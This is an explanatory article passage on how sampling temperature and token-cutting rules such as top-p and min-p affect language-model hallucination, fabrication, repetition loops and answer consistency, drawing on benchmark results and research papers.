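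The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best accuracy, Grok 4's, by 14 points, but had the same hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) gives the next version an accuracy of 53 per cent, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and a much lower hallucination rate of 50 per cent. The index rose by 17 points, almost all of it from questions on which the older model would have guessed wrongly. Since accuracy barely changed, the new model can't have withheld many answers that the old one got right, unless it learned enough new facts to make up for them.

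OpenAI's models kept guessing for longer. Their hallucination rate rose from 81 per cent for GPT-5 to 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher than Sol's. If Astra answered about 60 per cent of questions correctly, wrong answers fell from about 40 per cent of all questions for Sol to about 20 per cent for Astra. The higher accuracy explains at most 4 points of that drop, so at least 16 points must come from abstentions or partially correct answers.

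Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude Fable 5.1 gave right answers to 31 more questions in every 100 and wrong answers to about 7 fewer, but it declined to answer far less often. When it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one rather than decline.

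## What temperature does to the choice of words

Training determines which tokens a model finds likely, but the program that runs the model can change how often it draws the less likely ones. It does this with the temperature, T, a number by which it divides every logit before turning the logits into probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

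Here exp(x) means *e* to the power of x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. For the three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the earlier probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent become about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and about 51, 31 and 19 per cent at T = 2.

Raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing each logit zᵢ by T before applying the softmax. The original probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by a constant, so raising it to the power 1/T gives exp(zᵢ/T) divided by another constant, which the rescaling removes. A token four times as likely as another at T = 1 therefore becomes 16 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only twice as likely at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature above zero.

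At T = 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call this unbiased sampling if the program draws from the full vocabulary. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. As T grows very large, all tokens approach the same probability and the output turns into gibberish.

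*Temperature*, a documentation page from the AI company Mistral, gives the example of asking a small model to name the best mythical creature in one word. With greedy decoding, the model always answers "Dragon". At a temperature of 0.2, it can also begin with "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn".

### Known facts, wrong favourites and missing facts

The effect of temperature on errors depends on what the model has learned. The table gives the error rate in three invented cases where a single token decides the answer. In the first, the model has learned the fact and gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and two wrong answers 0.05 each. In the second, it gives the highest probability, 0.40, to a wrong answer, 0.35 to the right one and 0.25 to another wrong one. In the third, it has no information about a birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability.

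| Temperature | Known fact | Wrong favourite | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 64% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 66% | 99.7% |

For the known fact, lowering the temperature makes wrong answers less likely, as most people expect. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the right answer and 0.0025 for each wrong one. The wrong answers then make up 0.005 out of 0.815, or about 0.6 per cent.

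When the most likely answer is wrong, the right answer comes up about 35 per cent of the time at T = 1 and never at T = 0. Moderate changes in temperature barely affect how often it appears, because its probability lies between those of the two wrong answers, and it gains about as much from one as it loses to the other. Even at T = 0.1, it appears about a fifth of the time.

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, every date is equally likely, and no temperature above zero changes that, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power. At T = 0, the program has to break the tie by some fixed rule, and the date it prints is right for about one person in 365. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. With greedy decoding, it might have given the same one three times, which would have looked more like knowledge but been no better supported.

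A low temperature prevents accidental errors when the model's most likely answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it removes the variation that might have warned a user. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even at T = 1, because it tends to concentrate probability on the model's most likely answers.

### Likely tokens and likely answers

Most answers take more than one token, and the most likely first token does not always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a user asks for a birthday, and the model's first token is either A, which begins a sentence giving a date, or B, which begins "I don't know". A has a probability of 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely dates, so each complete answer with a date has a probability of 0.06. B has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation, so "I don't know" has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and gives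 one of the dates, even though "I don't know" is the most likely complete answer.

A lower temperature makes this worse. At T = 0.5 the probability of the abstention falls from 40 to 31 per cent. If the program could instead square the probabilities of complete answers and rescale those, the abstention would rise to 82 per cent. The two calculations give these weights to answers that start with A:

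- temperature: (10 × 0.06)² = 0.36
- complete answers: 10 × 0.06² = 0.036

The weight for B is 0.4², or 0.16, in both. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove the general result that low-temperature sampling is not the same as sharpening the distribution of complete answers. They say that people commonly confuse the two.

A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the difference comes from the rescaling. With temperature, the program rescales after every token. Squaring reduces each date's probability after A from 0.1 to 0.01, but since all ten shrink equally, rescaling brings them back to 0.1. The uncertainty that follows A therefore does not lower A's probability. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature compares the next tokens without using any information about what would follow them.

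At T = 0.1, the model in this example would abstain less than 2 per cent of the time, whereas the equivalent sharpening of complete answers would make it abstain almost always. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, proves that the two distributions can have almost nothing in common even when answers are only two tokens long.

Sampling from the sharpened distribution of complete answers takes a lot of computation, because the exact probabilities depend on every answer the model could give. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point and accepting or rejecting each rewrite based partly on the probability the model assigns it. They report that on mathematics, code and science questions, base models sampled this way nearly match, and sometimes beat, versions trained with reinforcement learning. *Scalable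 Power Sampling* (2026) reports that the method needs about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on one set of mathematics problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not reproduce the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the sharpening itself.

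The method would also be an unreliable defence against fabrication. If a misconception is the most likely complete answer, sharpening makes it more likely. The result also depends on how the probability is divided among different wordings. If the model spread its 0.4 evenly over ten ways of saying "I don't know", each would have a probability of only 0.04, and any single date would be more likely. Mistral's example has a small version of this problem, since the third-ranked token is "Drag", another way to begin "Dragon".

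### How small risks add up

Even a well-informed model gives a little probability to wrong tokens, and a long answer offers many chances to draw one. Suppose that at each position the right token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and a single wrong token has the other 0.1 per cent. At T = 1, the chance of at least one wrong token in an answer of 500 tokens is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

At T = 0.5, the chance of a wrong token at each position falls to about one in a million, and the chance that the whole answer contains any wrong token falls to about 0.05 per cent. At T = 1.5, the chance at each position is about 1 per cent, and more than 99 per cent of answers contain at least one wrong token.

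The risk is lower than this in real text, because many unlikely tokens are harmless, such as "large" in place of "big". The dangerous positions are the few where only one token is correct. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a school mathematics problem about the cost of sports gear. After "So the cleats cost", the most likely token was "20", which led to the right total of 115. When the program picked "30" instead, the model continued with "30 − 20 = 10" and arrived at 105. The later steps followed from the wrong token, much as ChatGPT's false explanations followed from a wrong opening "Yes" or "No".

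### Why low temperature can cause repetition loops

Greedy decoding would avoid that accident, but it can trap a model in a loop, where it repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025) found loops at low temperature in every open reasoning model they tested. They attribute the loops mainly to errors in what the models learned.

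In one example, the small model OpenThinker-3 1.5B was given a competition problem about arranging letters into two-letter words. With greedy decoding, it kept restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters and never finished. The researchers then gave the text from just before the final loop to QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output was used to train the small one. QwQ-32B continued the text, also with greedy decoding, and did not get stuck.

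One explanation is that useful steps are often hard to learn, while returning to an earlier point is easy. Suppose the training text takes a useful step 70 per cent of the time and goes back 30 per cent of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it gives each of them 14 per cent. Going back, at 30 per cent, is then the most likely single option. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again, although the model gives a total of 70 per cent to moving on. The five steps begin with different tokens, so their probabilities are not added together as they were for the ten dates in the birthday example, which shared an opening token.

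Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small network to navigate artificial mazes with five branches. With greedy decoding it reached the goal only 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for choosing a branch at random. They then trained a version on routes that sometimes explored wrong branches. At T = 1 it succeeded about 72 per cent of the time, but its routes were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Higher temperature let the network escape loops but did not help it learn which branch to take, so they call temperature a "stopgap".

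Loops can also arise when several options are equally good. A network that should give five branches 20 per cent each may give one of them 22 per cent, and it tends to prefer the same branch whenever it returns to that point. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a certainty. In another maze experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for sampling at the higher temperatures tested. The routes at T = 1 were about as long as a perfect learner's, so raising the temperature almost completely solved the problem in this experiment.

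Once a loop has begun, repetition strengthens it, because a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that already appears several times in the preceding text. When Pipis and colleagues trained a network on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless loop, its probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A slightly higher temperature may therefore prevent a loop from forming but fail to break a well-established one.

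The maze figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed an error in how they handled padding and retrained the networks. Their main conclusions did not change. The mazes are far simpler than real reasoning, so the results show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how often each one does so in a commercial model.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Higher temperatures are also a problem because there are so many wrong tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 wrong tokens each have a probability of one in a million. At T = 1 the program draws a wrong token 1 per cent of the time. At T = 2 it takes the square root of every probability, which gives the right token a weight of 0.995 and each wrong token a weight of 0.001. The wrong tokens have a combined weight of 10, so the error rate rises to 91 per cent.

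Developers therefore often combine temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows the result of each rule for the example at T = 2, with tokens discarded after the temperature adjustment.

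| Rule | Tokens kept | Chance of a wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,001 | 91% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | about 8,900 | 90% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Top-p does badly because the right token has only 9 per cent of the probability at this temperature, so the program has to add thousands of wrong ones to reach 90 per cent. If the program applied top-p before the temperature, it would keep only the right token, and the error rate would be zero. Two programs with identical settings can therefore behave very differently if they apply these steps in a different order.

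Nguyen and colleagues show the same pattern in real probabilities. Their prompt is an unfinished sentence about what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to make a rainbow. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent at T = 1 but only 34.4 per cent at T = 3. Top-p raised the latter figure only to 38.2 per cent, while min-p raised it to 80.9 per cent and left "sunlight" as the only alternative. Min-p kept a wide choice of words for a story in which a battle "ensued", where many continuations would fit.

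None of these rules supplies a missing fact. When the most likely token is wrong, all three still keep it, and a cut strict enough to leave one token gives the wrong answer every time. With 365 equally likely dates, min-p keeps them all, because each is as likely as the top one. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps 329 of them, and a date drawn from those is no more likely to be right than one drawn from all 365. Removing unlikely tokens prevents nonsense and slips, but the fabrications that mislead readers are usually made of plausible tokens, which these rules keep.

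### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both the quality and variety of text, especially at high temperatures. Their tests of Mistral 7B included GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (school math problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
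| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly holds up better as the temperature rises. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The result at T = 3 therefore suggests only that the model could still name an option. On both tests, each method did best at the lowest temperature in the table, where the difference between the methods was within the margin of error.

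The paper also reports that people preferred stories written with min-p, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, then reanalysed the evidence and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain temperature sampling. They compared min-p with each of the other methods on quality and variety at three temperatures. Only one of the 12 comparisons, on quality at T = 3, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

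Schaeffer and colleagues also reran GSM8K on models from four families, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings for each cutting rule. A method tested with more settings is more likely to get a high score by luck, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was then largely indistinguishable from the other methods. With a different prompt format, which Nguyen and colleagues had recommended, min-p did better than the others on 2 of 12 models.

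Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second human study, and they maintain that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p leads in the new study only under conditions where all the methods score worse than they do elsewhere. They accept that min-p may help at high temperatures and that new evidence could change their conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues are more convincing on whether min-p is better overall, because they gave each method the same amount of tuning. But both sides' results are compatible with the narrower claim that min-p limits the damage when someone has chosen a high temperature. A developer who wants fewer false statements has little reason to choose one.

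### Changing the temperature from token to token

A single temperature applies equally to a number in a calculation and an adjective in a story. Some methods adjust the temperature at each token according to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Troshin and colleagues point out that high entropy can mean either that there are many good ways to continue, so variety is welcome, or that the model has not determined the right answer, so a random draw is risky.

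Their alternative, selective sampling, tries to predict the harm directly. They define the risk at each position as:

risk = accuracy if the model continues greedily − average accuracy if it draws one token at random and then continues greedily

If the greedy continuation gives the right answer but 40 per cent of random draws lead to a wrong one, the risk is 0.4. The researchers estimated this risk by taking problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved with greedy decoding, trying several likely tokens at each position and checking the final answers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. The program takes the most probable token when the predicted risk is high, and otherwise samples at the chosen temperature with min-p.

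Selective sampling was tested on three sets of mathematics problems, with 25 answers to each problem. A single score combined accuracy and the variety of the correct answers across a range of temperatures. Selective sampling scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p and 0.35, 0.36 and 0.24 for an entropy-based method. The advantage was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below, where sampling is already close to greedy. A classifier trained on one set of problems also beat min-p on another, so what it had learned was not limited to the set it was trained on.

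These results cover one fairly small model, and each new model would need its own classifier. The method also relies on problems whose answers a program can check, which are easier to find in mathematics than in biography or law. The main limitation for fabrication is that the classifier learns only from problems that greedy decoding gets right. It can prevent random sampling from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, but if the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong birthday, switching to greedy decoding guarantees the wrong date.

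## How temperature changes errors in practice

Changing the temperature between T = 0 and T = 1 usually changes a model's error rate by only one or two percentage points. It has more effect on the kind of error the model makes. At T = 0, a model tends to give the same wrong answer every time and sometimes gets stuck in a loop. At middle settings, the wrong details vary more from one attempt to the next. Well above 1, the formatting breaks down, and then the text stops making sense.

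### Questions about things the documents leave out

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports by far the largest of these tests. The test used 172 billion tokens and covered 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. The documents filled about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of the prompt.

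Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used a program to turn it into documents from templates. Every question therefore had a known answer, and scoring needed no judging model. Some questions asked about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document. The correct response is that the information is missing, and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong.

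The table uses each model's lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures and hardware, so ordinary use should produce higher rates. The medians are calculated from the published figures.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest rate | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) |
| Median rate | 26% | 30% | 41% |
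| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Even with the shortest documents, the median model invented an answer to about one in four of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, no model's rate was below 10 per cent, although GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, was not tested at that length. The overall medians also cover different groups of models at different lengths. For the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths, the median rates were about 23, 22 and 41 per cent, so the sharp rise came only after 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 per cent to 14 and then 70, while Qwen3 Next's also started at 7 per cent but reached only 10.

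A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90 per cent of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. When the answer was missing, Llama fabricated one 49.5 per cent of the time and GLM 3.4 per cent. These figures only partly support Roig's conclusion that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. Roig calls the rates of the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 comparable, but the smaller one fabricated 40 per cent of the time and the larger one 27 per cent.

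Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. With 32,000 tokens, the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart in overall accuracy, while the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.2 3B (8.8 points) and Llama 3.1 405B (7.9 points). The largest gaps, up to about 12 points, were on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

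### Whether higher temperatures reduce fabrication

Roig claims that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, based on a count across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. T = 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations (47 per cent), and one of the three higher temperatures did so in the other 48.

This count doesn't support the claim. With four settings, T = 0 would come first by chance in about 25 per cent of combinations, or 22 or 23. It came first in nearly twice as many. The three higher temperatures came first in an average of 16 each, so T = 0 is the best single choice for someone who cannot test all four.

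Even that conclusion needs care, because 25 per cent is the right comparison only if the four settings rank in random order. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the combinations and fell steadily in the other half, T = 0 would rank first in half of them and last in the rest. A result of 47 per cent fits this pattern well. Roig counts only first places, but the raw results, which Roig has promised to publish, would show how often T = 0 ranked last.

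Counting winners also ignores the margins, which were small. With 32,000 tokens, switching from the combination of temperature and hardware type with the best overall accuracy to the one with the least fabrication lowered the fabrication rate by a median of about 0.2 percentage points and by 3.5 at most. Two servers of the same type, both running Qwen3 235B-A22B at T = 0, gave rates of 24.0 and 21.6 per cent, so many of the wins on either side may be noise. Where there is a trend, it can also contradict Roig's claim. With 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 7.7 per cent at T = 0 to 9.8 per cent at T = 1.

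Roig works for a vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and designed the test. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different test. The study covers only English documents and models available by the end of 2025, and it excludes closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. It is still the best evidence on temperature and missing information, because few other studies repeat each setting often enough to separate a small effect from chance.

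### Loops

Temperature had a much clearer effect on loops. Roig counted a response as a loop if it reached the length limit, so a very long answer that didn't loop would count too. With 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature. The table gives the percentage of looping responses for five of the ten models that Roig lists as significantly affected.

| Model | Document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
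|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In eight of the ten models, the failure rate fell with each increase in temperature. This would be expected if random draws let a model leave a loop that greedy decoding would continue until the length limit, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes. Moving from T = 0 to T = 1 reduced failures by 12 per 100 responses for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger effect than temperature usually has on accuracy, but by fewer than 3 per 100 for GLM 4.7.

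Roig weighs these gains against a two-point accuracy advantage for T = 0. But two points is the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperatures, and T = 0 was the most accurate setting in only 60 per cent of the combinations. A developer who raises the temperature above 0 therefore probably loses less accuracy than that. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. A loop is also less likely to mislead users than a fabrication, because they can see that a loop is an error.

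Reasoning models can loop without long documents, because they write long texts themselves. Pipis and colleagues tested models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted a reasoning model's response as looping if it contained the same stretch of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times, but required only 10 repeats for ordinary instruction-tuned models. At T = 0, the larger models within each family looped less. In the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, reasoning models looped heavily even where the instruction-tuned versions hardly did, despite the stricter definition for reasoning models.

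### Answering from memory

Without documents, temperature again makes little difference up to T = 1. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as either 26 or 27 August 1910. They counted recall as complete if a model gave both accounts and nothing wrong, partial if it gave only one, and failed if it gave neither or added a wrong one. They instructed models to admit when they did not know. They tested each of four open models at both T = 0 and T = 1, keeping everything else the same.

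| Model | Complete recall at T = 0 | Complete recall at T = 1 | Failed recall at T = 0 | Failed recall at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Failed recall is a closer measure of fabrication, although it also includes answers in which the model admits it doesn't know. It was slightly lower at T = 0 in three models and slightly higher in Gemma. The largest difference, 1.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B, amounts to about 15 questions.

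Other recent tests had similar results. *HalluHard* (2026), which tested models on difficult conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a study of document rewriting, detected errors fell slightly as the temperature rose, but the results varied too much to establish a trend. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested three small open models on TruthfulQA and found that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the temperature. This last result is weaker evidence because the scores measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer, and a false answer can resemble a true one.

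In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) gave four older models medical texts and scored their answers by similarity to a reference. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the scores of three instruction-tuned models varied by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of the baseline, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one of the two sets of questions. Tuning may explain the difference, since temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. But Falcon-7B was also the weakest of the four, so a lack of knowledge could explain it just as well.

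The idea that temperature hardly matters below 1 comes from Renze and Guven (2024), *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions from fields such as science, law and medicine, with ten attempts at each. No model's accuracy changed significantly between T = 0 and T = 1. They also gave GPT-3.5 a 1,000-question exam, where the differences in accuracy had a p-value of 0.403, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40 per cent of the time.

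With 100 questions, a real difference of a few points could fail to reach significance. Multiple choice is also a poor test of fabrication, because a model that only picks a letter has no chance to invent a date or title. The newer studies matter more because they use open-ended questions, and they reach much the same conclusion.

### The same error or a new one

GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures in only two of Renze and Guven's ten subjects: the analytical reasoning questions of an American law school test, and school mathematics. The cause was what they call all-or-nothing behaviour. At T = 0 the model tended to get a problem either right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, while at higher temperatures its results on the same problem varied between attempts. Average accuracy across the problems stayed about the same.

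Temperature can make a large difference to the user even when the average error rate stays the same. At T = 0, asking a question again would almost never help, while at T = 0.7 a second attempt might well produce a different answer.

Some errors persist at higher temperatures. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that Mistral and Qwen models had answered confidently and wrongly, and sampled ten answers to each. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82 and 86 per cent of the answers repeated the same wrong name. At 0.7 the figure was still 68 per cent for Mistral and 72 per cent for Qwen, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1 per cent of answers. At 1.0 the models repeated the error less often, but their answers became more varied without becoming more accurate.

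These models behaved like the invented case in which the most probable answer was wrong. The right answer was much rarer here, so the models must have given it very little probability. The study chose errors that were confident from the start, so its percentages do not describe errors in general. But they show that getting the same name ten times is poor evidence that the name is right. When no answer is much more probable than the others, a model's errors look more like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

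### Computer code

Code is useful for studying temperature because researchers can run it to see whether it works. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) had ChatGPT write short pieces of code at several temperatures. At T = 0, 36.4 per cent of the responses passed the tests, compared with 37.7 per cent at T = 2, a difference that was not significant. It is surprising that such a high temperature did no harm, but another setting may have removed the unlikely tokens.

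Temperature changed which tasks ChatGPT solved. At T = 0, it could fail a fairly simple task on every attempt, while the number of tasks it solved at least once was highest at temperatures of 1.2 and 2. A higher temperature therefore helps a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. Someone asking for a person's birthday has no such test, so extra attempts produce more dates without showing which is correct.

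Other studies of code found that higher temperatures did some harm. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), which had seven models complete bug-prone code, quality peaked at a temperature of around 0.7, though the exact peak varied between models. The models reproduced code from their training data less often as the temperature rose. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) used 20 problems, with three attempts at each, and found that a model succeeded less often and less consistently at T = 1 than at lower settings. Results barely fell on arithmetic problems but fell sharply on logic and on graph traversal (finding a way through a network of linked points).

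The three studies disagree on the best temperature, and the last is too small to resolve the disagreement. The difference between types of problem is still plausible, because a task with many dependent steps has more points where one unlucky token can make the result wrong.

### Above T = 1

Above a temperature of 1, the effects become large. In Renze and Guven's tests, GPT-3.5's accuracy was stable up to 1, then dropped quickly and reached zero at around 1.6, where the text was incoherent. Sun and Zhang used a model to simulate shoppers choosing between brands and found that it gave erratic and nonsensical responses above 1.8.

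The temperature at which performance breaks down depends on the model's size and the task. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They measured six abilities in small (1 to 4 billion parameters), medium (6 to 13 billion) and large (40 to 80 billion) models. The table gives the largest relative variation in score across temperatures for any model in each size group.

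| Ability | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Summarising | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |

Translation suffered most, probably because a sentence has few good translations and many bad ones. Summaries by the large models barely changed. Medium and large models did best at creative writing at a temperature of about 1.3, where they also did slightly better on causal reasoning.

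The ability to follow instructions stayed roughly level up to T = 1, then dropped abruptly between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B, a medium model by this definition, whose mathematics score with top-p collapsed between 1 and 1.5.

Some of the early damage is to the answer's format. Li and colleagues built a program that picks a temperature for each prompt, and tried it on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At T = 1 the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 20 per cent, though guessing would score about 50. A score that far below chance suggests many of its answers were not a usable "yes" or "no". With the chosen temperatures it scored 50 per cent, so the program seems to have restored the format without adding knowledge. The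 program made no difference to a large model, Mixtral 8x7B.

Li and colleagues tested compressed versions of models from 2023 and 2024. They also applied top-p at 0.9, so without it, output might deteriorate at lower temperatures than they found. GPT-3.5 graded three of the six abilities, and they concede that they could not verify its grades without checking every case by hand. The finding about size is still convincing because it holds for all six, including the three that GPT-3.5 did not grade.

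### What developers advise

The common advice to use T = 0 for factual work no longer matches what several developers recommend. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek, OpenAI and others suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Most of the recommended settings that Pan and colleagues list for open models are in the same range, including 1.0 for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for the OLMo models. Pan and colleagues found hardly any difference in recall between T = 0 and T = 1 for four of these models, so following the developers' advice should reduce accuracy very little.

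Google strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. *HalluHard* quotes this guidance, which predates Gemini 4. None of these studies cites advice from Anthropic, although Pan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 at T = 0.

OpenAI used to let customers set the temperature of its models. Renze and Guven report that GPT-3.5 accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.7, and that GPT-4 accepted 0 to 2, with a default of 1. OpenAI gave no reason for either default. By February 2026, according to *HalluHard*, users could not set the temperature of the GPT models in its tests, which included GPT-5. Yet Pan and colleagues later listed a temperature of 0 for all the commercial systems they tested, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.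 OpenAI may have restored the setting for those models, or the requested temperature may have had no effect, in which case the results published for "temperature 0" come from models running at their default.

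## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice

On most servers, the same prompt does not give the same text every time at T = 0, even though the program always takes the most probable token. The number of other requests a server is handling can slightly change the results of its arithmetic. This can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

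### Repeatable, stable and correct answers

People often choose T = 0 because they want reliable answers, but "reliable" can mean three things. Output is repeatable if the same prompt always produces the same text. It is stable if rewording the prompt without changing its meaning doesn't change the answer. It is correct if the answer is true.

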